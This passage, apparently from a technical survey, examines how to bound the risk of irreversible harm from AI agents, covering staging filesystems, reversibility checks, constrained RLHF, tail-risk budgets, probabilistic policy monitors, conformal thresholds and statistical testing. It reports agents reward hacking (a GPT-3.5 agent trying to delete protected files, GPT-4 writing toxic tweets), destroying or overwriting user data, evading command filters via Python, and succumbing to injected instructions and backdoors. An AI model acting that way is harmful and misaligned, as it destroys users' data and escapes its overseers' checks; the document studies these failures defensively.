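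Simple ways of asking for help seem to work in practice. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when a robot is in an irreversible state, so that it can call for help instead of wasting effort. Plaut reports a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, in which a prompt told the models to quit when they couldn't rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The test didn't include a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

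### Making the action reversible

Designers can also change the system so that a mistake is no longer permanent. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that sits between a coding agent and the user's files. It has three parts:

- Staging holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them.
- Snapshots record the staged files between commands, so the agent can see what a command changed and go back.
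- Progressive permission asks the user about sensitive files and lets them adjust the rules during the run.

YoloFS works on the effects of a command, so the agent's phrasing doesn't matter. Filters that look for dangerous commands are easy to get around, because an agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in staging, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and interrupted the user less often.

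Eleven tasks are too few to establish a rate of self-correction, since eight successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The staging is stronger evidence of safety because it doesn't depend on the agent correcting itself, but it covers only changes to files. It can't recall a secret the agent has already sent, and it wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which went through a cloud provider's API.

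For tools that act on outside systems, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for a way back before the call. An expert first describes how each tool's effects can be undone, and gives each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 for confidence. The software turns the entries into scores:

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | w |
| The effect is reversible if a stated condition holds now | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
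| Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

POLAR searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or no complete sequence exists. If w is 1, a booking that the agent can cancel with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 and goes ahead, while one with a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7 and is blocked.

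Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, running each combination of model and business 150 times. POLAR helped in 8 of the 18 combinations. For the airline, it raised the average task reward of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models did worse. In the shop, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Blocking an irreversible action makes the agent fail when the customer wants that action.

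Kang and colleagues point out that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so these results are better evidence of the check's drawbacks than of its benefit. The score isn't a probability of recovery, so a threshold of 0.80 can't be converted into δ. POLAR also doesn't test whether the undo sequence works, so a mistaken entry, such as a backup that the same call would erase, could let a harmful action through.

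### What waiting is worth

When an action has no inverse, the agent can often still postpone it and learn more. Suppose an agent needs storage space and finds an old volume. With probability p somebody still needs the data, and deleting it would then cost 1,000 hours of work. The agent has three options:

- Delete the volume now, at an average cost of 1,000p hours.
- Keep it and set up other storage, which costs 8 hours.
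- Announce the deletion and wait for objections, which costs 2 hours in delays. If somebody needs the data, the agent keeps it and sets up other storage, so the average cost is 2 + 8p hours.

Waiting loses fewer hours on average than deleting now when 2 + 8p < 1,000p, or when p is above 2/992 (about 0.2%). It loses fewer than keeping the volume when p is below 75%. If p is 0.8%, deleting and keeping each lose 8 hours on average, while waiting loses about 2.1. Because waiting is best over such a wide range, the agent needs only a rough estimate of p.

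In practice some owners will miss the announcement. If it reaches only 90% of them, the average loss from waiting is 2 + 107.2p hours, and waiting is the best option when p is between about 0.22% and 5.6%.

A chance constraint gives different cut-offs. With a cost limit L of 10 hours and a δ of 0.1%, the agent may delete the volume now only if p is at most 0.1%. If the agent announces the deletion and waits, and the announcement reaches 90% of owners, the chance of a large loss falls to a tenth of p, so the agent may use this option if p is at most 1%. At a p of 3%, waiting has the lowest average cost but breaks the constraint, so the agent has to keep the volume.

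The length of the wait matters too. Suppose p is 1%, each day of delay loses one hour, and half of the remaining owners respond each day. The first day of waiting saves about 5 hours on average, the second 2.5, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.6. The agent should therefore wait three days, because the fourth saves less than the hour it loses.

### Harm from delay and from too many questions

Waiting isn't always safe. If the storage is about to fill up and stop the company's systems, a delay might lose 50 hours instead of 2. Waiting is then never the best option in the example, and the agent should delete the volume if p is below 0.8% and set up other storage otherwise. An agent that finds malware destroying files may have even less time. Plaut notes that people can be too slow to check every action and suggests that an agent do nothing or follow a cautious fallback policy until help arrives.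 The planner has to include the harm from that fallback in C, or it will treat every delay as harmless.

Zhong and colleagues report that users who face constant approval prompts often approve everything without reading, or turn the prompts off. Asking less often can therefore prevent more harm, provided the agent is good at picking the risky commands. As an invented example, suppose one command in 1,000 is destructive, and a user who has to approve all 1,000 catches it 20% of the time. Suppose also that if the agent asks about only the 20 riskiest commands, these include the destructive one 95% of the time, and the user reads carefully enough to catch it in 90% of those cases. The user would then stop the destructive command about 86% of the time.

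Even a careful user may not learn enough from an approval prompt to decide. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary build command that runs a malicious script, which reads the user's private key and changes the shell's settings. The prompt shows only the build command. Staging instead lets the user review all the changed files in one session at the end. But a user can accept a long list of staged changes without reading it, so a designer may want to keep the old versions for some time afterward.

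## Applying a risk limit to language-model agents

A language-model agent writes its plans as text and acts by calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's API. Nobody can list all the situations the agent might reach, so a planner can't work backwards through them as it could in a small MDP. A designer can still apply a risk limit when training the model, choosing among its plans, or checking each tool call before it runs.

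### Limits in training

Developers commonly adjust a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model that scores how harmful a response is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives its objective as

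maximise E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Safe RLHF constrains only the expected cost, so a model can satisfy the constraint and still occasionally produce very harmful responses. The threshold d is also hard to set. The cost model learns from people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful, and its predictions depend only on the difference between the two costs. Adding 5 to every cost would therefore fit the judgements equally well, so comparisons alone can't determine what value of d is acceptable. To address this, Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones.

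Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, leave out those terms and add a final test:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the model under a stricter condition, that the average cost plus K standard deviations is at most τ.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the average cost from the test part. Release the model if this limit is at most τ, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

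The procedure has at most a δ chance of releasing a model whose average cost is above τ. This doesn't limit how often a released model causes a large cost, and neither does the margin in step 2, which only allows for error in the estimated average. In its basic form, K is about 0.016 for 10,000 responses and a δ of 5%.

The guarantee also assumes that the average cost of the test sample is roughly normally distributed, a poor assumption for rare, large harms. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 responses, a test of 300 responses has a 74% chance of missing it. Chittepu and colleagues tried the method on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that the resulting models were more harmless and helpful than those trained with earlier methods.

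Other researchers use risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this avoided harmful text better than standard RLHF, with a marginal loss of fluency on one measure. However, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that simple sampling discards every response outside that fraction. If the fraction is 1%, a batch of 1,000 responses leaves ten to learn from.

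Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed. Ideally, the new model's Q would be lower at every q. The training condition is weaker:

average over q of max(Q_reference(q) − Q_new(q), 0) ≥ κ

This constraint counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. Suppose every response of the reference model costs 2, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%. The left side is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the new model passes with κ at 1, although its worst responses cost 50 times as much as the reference model's. A designer can prevent this by giving more weight to the highest quantiles. If all the weight is on the worst 1%, the left side is zero and the new model fails. In tests, the method's responses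 were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and about as helpful.

These methods usually treat a single response as the whole episode. An agent produces many outputs in a run, and the harm depends on what its tools do with them, so a risk limit on each response does not bound the cost C of a run.

### Choosing among plans

An agent that keeps improving its work in response to feedback can drift into causing harm. Pan and colleagues, who named this "in-context reward hacking", found that GPT-4 wrote more toxic tweets when it tried to increase engagement, and that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, try to prevent this by searching for a safer plan:

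1. The model writes three to five safety constraints for the task, such as "do not delete protected files".
2. It generates several candidate plans that take these constraints into account.
3. It combines the candidates with the best ratings and rewrites those with the worst.
4. GPT-4o ranks the results. The agent uses the best one, or stops if all of them break the constraints.

In simulated tool tasks, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 22–33% to 4–7%, depending on the model. For GPT-3.5, the paper gives the remaining rate as 7.0% in one table and 2.1% in another. GPT-4's helpfulness score dropped slightly, from 7.57 to 7.28. In the tweet test, a simpler prompt that told the model to put safety first did better than LCO on two of the four models.

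LCO lowered the measured rate of unsafe plans, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate. Its formal objective subtracts side effects from reward at each step and sets no limit on their cost or probability. GPT-4o picks the plans and GPT-4, a similar model, counts the unsafe ones, so any harm that both miss would make the measured rate too low. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with people in 92.5% of cases, so it disagreed in 7.5%, which is at least as high as the unsafe rates they measured.

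The bound for picking the best of n samples doesn't apply to methods that combine and rewrite plans. The bound works because every plan comes from the trusted distribution, but these methods can produce plans that the model would almost never have written.

### A budget for the whole run

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (TAS) checks each action during the run against a budget B that all the steps share. The software keeps a running total of the cost so far, Cₜ, so the remaining budget is B − Cₜ. Before each step, it does the following:

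1. Take the agent's proposed action and sample K possible outputs for it from the language model.
2. Assign a cost to each output and sort the costs from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate a weighted average M of the highest costs.
4. Let the step go ahead if M is at most B − Cₜ. If the two are equal, end the run after this step.
5. If M is too high, reject the action and sample another. If several retries fail, end the run with a standard safe reply.

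The formula for M is

M = Σ w(k) × c(k), for k from αK to K

where c(k) is the k-th lowest cost and the weights w(k) are proportional to e^(k/K) and add up to 1. The experiments used K = 200, α = 0.95 and B = 20, so M covers the 11 highest costs. Their weights range only from 8.9% to 9.3%, which makes M almost the same as the ordinary tail average.

Suppose 195 of the 200 outputs cost 2 and the other five cost 60. The average is 3.45, well within a budget of 20. But M is about 28.8, so the software rejects the action.

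The stated aim is to keep the tail of the whole run's cost within B, but each check covers only the next step. A step can pass with almost a 5% chance of exceeding the remaining budget, so over ten independent steps the chance of exceeding it at some point could approach 40%. The paper has no theorem bounding this risk for the whole run.

The method's main tests use Agent Security Bench, in which an attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

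| Attack | No defence | Best earlier defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor with a hidden trigger | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

When there was no attack, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with the defence and 61.8% without it. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.5% to 3.9% on GPT-4o and from 6.8% to 1.4% on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent-SafetyBench, its safety score rose from 0.625 to 0.908. The method takes 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent without a defence, mostly because of the sampling.

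These are large improvements, but the remaining rates are far above any threshold a company would accept for deleted data. Most of the tests also involve an attacker, whereas the published accounts of the PocketOS deletion don't mention one.

The paper also tests versions of TAS with one part removed. With GPT-4o and malicious instructions in the prompt, attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time against the full method. Replacing the tail with the average raised this to 71.8%, and removing the budget raised it to 73.3%. But the rate with no defence was 55.5%, and it is hard to see why part of a defence would be worse than none, so these results are weak evidence for which part matters. Removing the weights raised the rate to 67.5%, even though the weights are so close to equal that they change M by no more than about 2.5%.

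### What the scores justify

The costs in TAS come from a set of rules and a language model, GPT-5 mini. The rules first look for words in the tool's name and arguments. Words such as "search" and "read" suggest low risk, while "delete", "send" and "email" suggest danger. This gives a risk level with a base cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12. The rule-based cost is then

base × operation × destination × personal data + name penalty

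The operation factor is 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for an irreversible action. The destination factor is 1.8 if the arguments contain an outside address and 1 otherwise. Personal data or passwords can multiply the cost by up to 2.5, and a suspicious tool name adds up to 2.

Applied to some invented tool calls with no name penalty, the rules give these costs:

| Tool call | Calculation | Cost |
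|---|---|---|
| Search files | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Delete an internal volume | 6 × 2.2 | 13.2 |
| Send an email to a customer | 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 | at least 38.9 |
| Delete a volume at an outside web address | 12 × 2.2 × 1.8 | at least 47.5 |

With a budget of 20, these rules would let an agent delete an internal volume but stop it from emailing a customer. The email scores higher because its tool name contains two danger words and its arguments contain an outside address. The scores don't depend on what is on the volume or whether a backup exists.

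TAS combines the rule-based cost with a score from a language model, which may correct some of these errors. The model rates the call from 0 to 1 using the tool's name, its shortened arguments, the features found by the rules and the context of the task. But neither score is measured in units of harm, so a budget of 20 doesn't correspond to any number of dollars or lost hours. TAS uses a budget of 20 because it gave a good balance of safety and task success under one of the attacks in the paper's main results. A company could use the scores to decide which actions deserve a closer look, but it would have to compare them with actual losses before it could use them to establish P(C > L) ≤ δ.

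The sampling doesn't compensate for poor scores. All 200 outputs come from the agent's own model, so their variation reflects what the model might write rather than what the tool will do. If the model wrongly treats a token as valid only in staging, all 200 outputs may reflect the same mistake.

The samples can also miss rare harm. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing among the 200 samples. If it appears once and the others cost nothing, its weight is only 9.3%, so its cost would have to be about 215 to exceed a full budget of 20. The rules can assign a cost of at most about 121, so the output could not exceed that budget on its own.

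The paper tests the effect of inaccurate scores by randomly changing 10% of them. This raised the attack success rate only from 45.2% to 45.6%, but lowered task success from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors tend to average out over 200 samples, but a systematic error, such as underestimating every deletion, would not.

The paper also reports that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 3.9% of risky cases were missed and 36.7% of benign cases were flagged. But the first number equals the attack success rate, and the second equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, so they seem to describe the agent as a whole and not the accuracy of the scores. The scorer's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal. If that field was filled in during the tests, the scorer had information it wouldn't have in real use.

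### A bound on breaking a rule

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cost with the yes-or-no question of whether a tool call would break a written policy. Its monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation and blocks the call if the bound is too high.

In one example, an agent may not send an outside service anything that depends on a message about a confidential client. The agent wants to summarise revenue figures using two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of concerning the client and the second a 0.25 probability. A simple monitor that checks each message separately against a cut-off of 0.5 clears both and allows the call to the service.

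The relevant probability is that at least one message concerns the client. If the two are independent, it is

1 − (0.55 × 0.75) = 0.59

The probability that at least one of the two messages concerns the client is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they never both do, and 0.45 if the second does only when the first does. The monitor has no information about which case applies, so it uses 0.70 and blocks the call.

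Assuming independence can also understate risk when harm requires two failures. Suppose a redaction tool misses sensitive text in 10% of files, and an agent runs it twice on the same file. If the two passes were independent, there would be a 1% chance that both fail. But a tool that misses something once will probably miss it again, so the chance could still be 10%. Similarly, if a volume has a 5% chance of holding production data and its backup has a 10% chance of being lost with it, assuming independence gives a 0.5% chance of losing both the data and the backup, but the chance could be as high as 5%.

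For longer runs, the monitor uses rules for how each command passes on sensitive information. A copy of a file is sensitive if the original is. A merged file is sensitive if either source is. A redacted file is sensitive if the original is and the redaction fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply these rules to an agent that does the following:

1. It redacts file A, which has a 90% chance of being sensitive. The redaction has a 10% chance of failing.
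2. It merges the result with file B, which has a 20% chance of being sensitive.
3. It copies the merged file and sends it to an outside company.

If the events are independent, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when the original file is sensitive and file B is not. The redacted file is then sensitive with probability 0.1, and the merged file with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks risks of 30% or more would stop the merged file only if it used the worst-case probability.

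An exact calculation searches for the joint distribution with the highest risk by considering every possible combination of facts. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion combinations. The faster method uses only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which takes 496 numbers. It searches for the highest risk among all sets of numbers that satisfy certain conditions. Every real joint distribution satisfies them, so the search includes the true worst case. Some of these sets match no real distribution, so the calculated risk may be too high, but never too low.

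### How good the bound is

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 runs of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark, leaving out cases too complex for the exact calculation. They counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that each method blocked on Intercode.

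| Threshold | Cut-off for each fact | Independence, probabilities within range | Independence, highest probabilities | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.6% | 60.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 83.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 93.9% | 63.6% | 93.9% | 100% |

The inputs in these tests were ranges, such as a 10% to 30% chance that a file is sensitive. Of the simulations that assumed independence, the first drew values from within each range and the second used the top of each range. Much of the first simulation's shortfall therefore came from drawing values within the ranges, not from assuming independence.

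The new method made no unnecessary blocks on Intercode in this test. On ATBench, 1.7% of its blocks at the highest threshold were unnecessary. The method took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for an earlier method that also does not assume independence.

The monitor can also use known relationships between facts. In a version of Intercode where all the files tended to be sensitive together, the simulation that assumed independence overestimated the risk, and 39% of its blocks at the 20% threshold were unnecessary. The new method used the correlation and reduced that share to 2%.

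In these tests, the fast calculation agrees closely with the exact one. The tests don't measure how often an agent leaks data, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random. The Intercode runs also didn't contain a final step of sending data, so the researchers added one.

### What the bound assumes

The result is a guarantee only if the input probabilities are correct. An engineer can run the redaction tool on labelled files and use an upper confidence limit on its failure rate, but those files must resemble the ones the agent will handle. The classifier's probabilities must also be accurate.

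The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this can hold if the tools receive only trusted inputs or can withstand manipulation, but they don't test it. If an attacker found a way of writing secrets that the redaction tool always missed, the tool's failure rate would rise from 10% to 100%. The merged file in the example would then have at least a 90% chance of being sensitive, while the monitor would still report 30%.

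The policy also has to cover the harm in question. Someone must define how each command changes the facts the monitor tracks, which is difficult when agents write their own scripts. In the PocketOS case, a policy against deleting production data would have helped only if the monitor had accounted for the possibility that the token worked outside staging.

On long runs, the bound can become too high to be useful. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. The monitor would block the result at any threshold, even if the true risk were much lower. Asking a person to approve such cases would bring back the problem of too many prompts.

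The threshold also has to apply to the whole run, because the risks of sending separate files add up. A designer can ensure this by having the monitor bound the probability that at least one file sent so far is sensitive.

### Asking for help at a known error rate

Conformal prediction can bound how often an agent's set of possible actions leaves out the right one. Suppose a designer has 99 past situations and knows the right action in each. The designer gives each right action a score, which is higher if the model assigned the action a lower probability, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cut-off. In a new situation, the agent keeps every action whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new situation comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the agent keeps the right action with a probability of at least 90%.

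KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with a language model, uses this kind of calibration and asks a person for help when more than one option remains, according to *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026).

A conformal guarantee is an average over situations. If 1% of a coding agent's situations involve production data, the agent could leave out the right action in all of them and still meet a 90% target. The guarantee also counts all mistakes equally, whether a wrong filename or a deleted database. It no longer holds if the agent starts to encounter different kinds of situations.

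Later methods for robots rely more on the model's judgement. Introspective planning prompts the model to assess its uncertainty before deciding whether to act or ask. Sobczak and colleagues have a language model score each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for references to things that don't exist, and for contradictions with the map. The robot acts, asks or refuses depending on the sum of these scores, weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

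The researchers found that a combined score can hide a serious problem. If a home has no piano, the instruction "Go to the piano" might score 0.9 for a missing object and zero for everything else. The weighted total is only 0.36, so the robot would ask a question about a destination that doesn't exist. They therefore added a separate limit for each score, so that the robot refuses the instruction. In tests on 206 instructions, the method was better than ordinary planners at noticing ambiguous and contradictory ones. It offers no guarantee, because the scores come from a language model and the researchers set the weights by trial on a small sample.

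### Predicting harm with a learned model

*DreamGuard* also uses conformal thresholds, but to limit false alarms rather than missed harm. Its learned world model gives each proposed action one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over the run. Danger builds up, for example, when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file.

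To set the threshold for pausing a run, the designers record the highest combined score in each of a set of safe runs. They choose the threshold so that only a fraction α of similar safe runs would exceed it. This guarantee limits how often the software pauses safe runs, but not how many harmful runs it allows to continue.

The designers set the thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and reused them on three others:

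| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false-alarm rate rose as much as eightfold on the new benchmarks, where the guarantee no longer applied. Even the SafetyDrift result is uncertain, because the test seems to have had only 27 harmful and 27 safe runs. For every method compared on that benchmark, the shares of harmful and safe runs flagged are multiples of 1/27. If so, the 3.7% false-alarm rate comes from a single flagged safe run.

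DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, much less than checks that use a large language model. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of task performance, the best balance among the methods compared. However, it only improves the measured rate of harm and does not bound the probability of harm.

The same technique could limit missed harm if the designers used examples of harmful runs to set the threshold. To guarantee that at most 1% of harmful runs went unflagged, they would need at least 99 examples, all from the same distribution as the harm the agent might cause in use. Simulated attacks can supply that many examples, but real disasters are too rare.

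## Setting the threshold and testing whether the agent meets it

Real disasters are too rare to calibrate a monitor with, but an agent that runs often enough will still cause some. The threshold δ therefore has to depend on how many times the agent will run, and someone has to test whether the agent stays below it.

### From total harm to one run

If an agent has a probability δ of exceeding its cost limit in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent runs is

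1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

With δ at 1% and n at 1,000, this is 99.996%, and the company should expect about ten such runs. A company that wants a total chance of at most 1% has to divide that 1% by the number of runs, which gives 0.001% per run. By Boole's inequality, which planners also use to share risk among the steps of a run, the 1% limit then holds even if the runs aren't independent.

When a company can absorb a harm many times, the expected number of events is a more natural starting point. If the company can accept ten lost afternoons a year and the agent runs 10,000 times a year, δ can be 0.1%.

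The right threshold, δ, depends on whose runs are counted. A company that runs an agent 1,000 times a year with a δ of 0.001% per run should expect one disaster a century. A developer whose customers ran the same agent ten million times a day would see about 100 disasters a day. Each customer might reasonably accept the risk, while the developer, or a regulator responsible for all the customers, would want a much smaller δ. The threshold also has to shrink as use grows. Ten times as many runs require a δ ten times smaller to keep the expected number of disasters the same.

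### Thresholds in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators derived their best-known threshold by the same kind of division. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the calculation in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes. Historically, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. The agency then assumes, arbitrarily by its own admission, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, so each may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

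A company could do the same for an agent. If it accepts a 1% chance of disaster a year, runs the agent 10,000 times a year and identifies ten kinds of disaster, it can allow each kind a probability of one in ten million per run.

The aviation limits are looser for less severe failures. The limit per flight hour is one in ten million for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that could cause minor injuries or significantly increase the crew's workload.

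Larger harms should have smaller thresholds, partly because each occurrence adds more to the average cost of a run. If an agent loses $10,000 in one run out of 1,000, this adds $10 to the average. A loss of $1,000,000 adds the same $10 only if it happens in one run out of 100,000. A company should set δ even lower for a loss that would bankrupt it. A Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances also tightens its limit faster than the harm grows. It limits the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people to 1/(1,000 × N²), so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times rarer.

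Thresholds can also depend on who bears the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. By analogy, people who never chose to use an agent, such as the rental customers whose bookings PocketOS lost, have a claim to a stricter threshold than the company that runs it.

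Both fields require more than meeting a numerical limit. British operators whose risk is below the limit must still reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rules out deliberately using up the remaining risk allowance, which a chance constraint alone permits. Aviation rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. Railway's old API would have violated an equivalent rule, since one call deleted both the database and its backups.

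Aviation is also a poor precedent for putting a probability on software failure. In a 1988 circular, AC 25.1309-1A, the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote that its methods generally don't apply directly to software, because nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain after development and testing. Regulators instead require stricter development processes for more critical software. The alternative, measuring the failure rate, requires a great many runs.

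### What a clean test establishes

Suppose an agent gets through n independent test runs without exceeding the cost limit. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A threshold of 0.001% therefore requires 300,000 clean runs. At ten minutes each, they would take almost six years one after another, or about two days with 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the agent needs about 460,000 runs. Aviation's threshold of one in a billion per flight hour would require three billion clean flight hours at 95% confidence.

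The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a particular agent that passes has a 95% probability of being safe, because if a developer tested only unsafe agents, every one that passed would be unsafe.

Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.0005%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure.

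The runs also have to cover many different tasks. A developer could reach 300,000 runs by running 300 tasks 1,000 times each, but this would mostly measure how much the agent's behaviour varies on those 300 tasks. Even if the tasks are a random sample of what users ask for and none triggers a deletion, up to 1% of users' tasks could still trigger one every time.

### When the agent fails some of the tests

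Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard bound for tests with failures in 1934. If the agent fails k of n runs, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 5%, summing over i from 0 to k

With no failures, this reduces to the calculation above. When failures are rare, the bound is close to a constant divided by n:

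| Failures | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,696,000 |

The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.001% would pass a fixed test 5% of the time. It would pass about 9% of the time if the developer started with 300,000 runs, extended the test to 474,000 after one failure, and then to 630,000 after a second. Testing many versions of an agent and reporting the best introduces the same selection error that affects plans chosen by search.

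### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs needed by making dangerous situations more common in the test than in use, then giving each failure less weight. If a kind of run has probability P in use and Q in the test, each failure in it gets a weight of P/Q. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of test runs. The method for language-model outputs described earlier makes failures more common by sampling from a less safe model. For an agent, the tester can change the situation instead.

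Suppose the agent has access to a token that can delete production data in only one of every 10,000 runs, and it misuses the token in 10% of those runs. In ordinary testing, it would misuse the token about once in 100,000 runs, a rate of 0.001%. The tester instead sets up 2,000 runs and puts the token in half of them, which leads to about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by the token's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is therefore 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again 0.001%.

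This works only if the tester knows how often the token appears in use. If it actually appears in one run in 100, the rate of disasters is 100 times the estimate.

The method also gives little information about dangers that the tester didn't think of. If none of the 1,000 runs without the token fail, the upper bound on their failure rate is still 0.3%, 300 times the threshold. If one of them fails, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate from 0.001% to about 0.1%. Importance sampling can therefore measure the risk from a known danger with few runs, but bounding the total risk still takes many ordinary runs or a separate reason to think that runs without the token are safe.

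### OpenAI's destructive-action tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a test of whether a coding agent can complete its task without overwriting the user's changes and data. The testers plant these changes in the workspace adversarially. Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
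|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

An agent that did nothing would score 1.00 in the first column, so the second column is needed to show whether a cautious agent still does the task. Sol overwrote planted data more often than GPT-5.5, but when it left the data alone, it did the task correctly slightly more often (53% compared with 50%). OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, which matters because a gap of five points could easily be chance with 100 tasks but probably not with 1,000.

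In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions. OpenAI gives two possible reasons for the lower score in July. It compares models using recent snapshots, whose scores can vary slightly from earlier ones, and its earlier tests used extra prompts telling the model to be careful.

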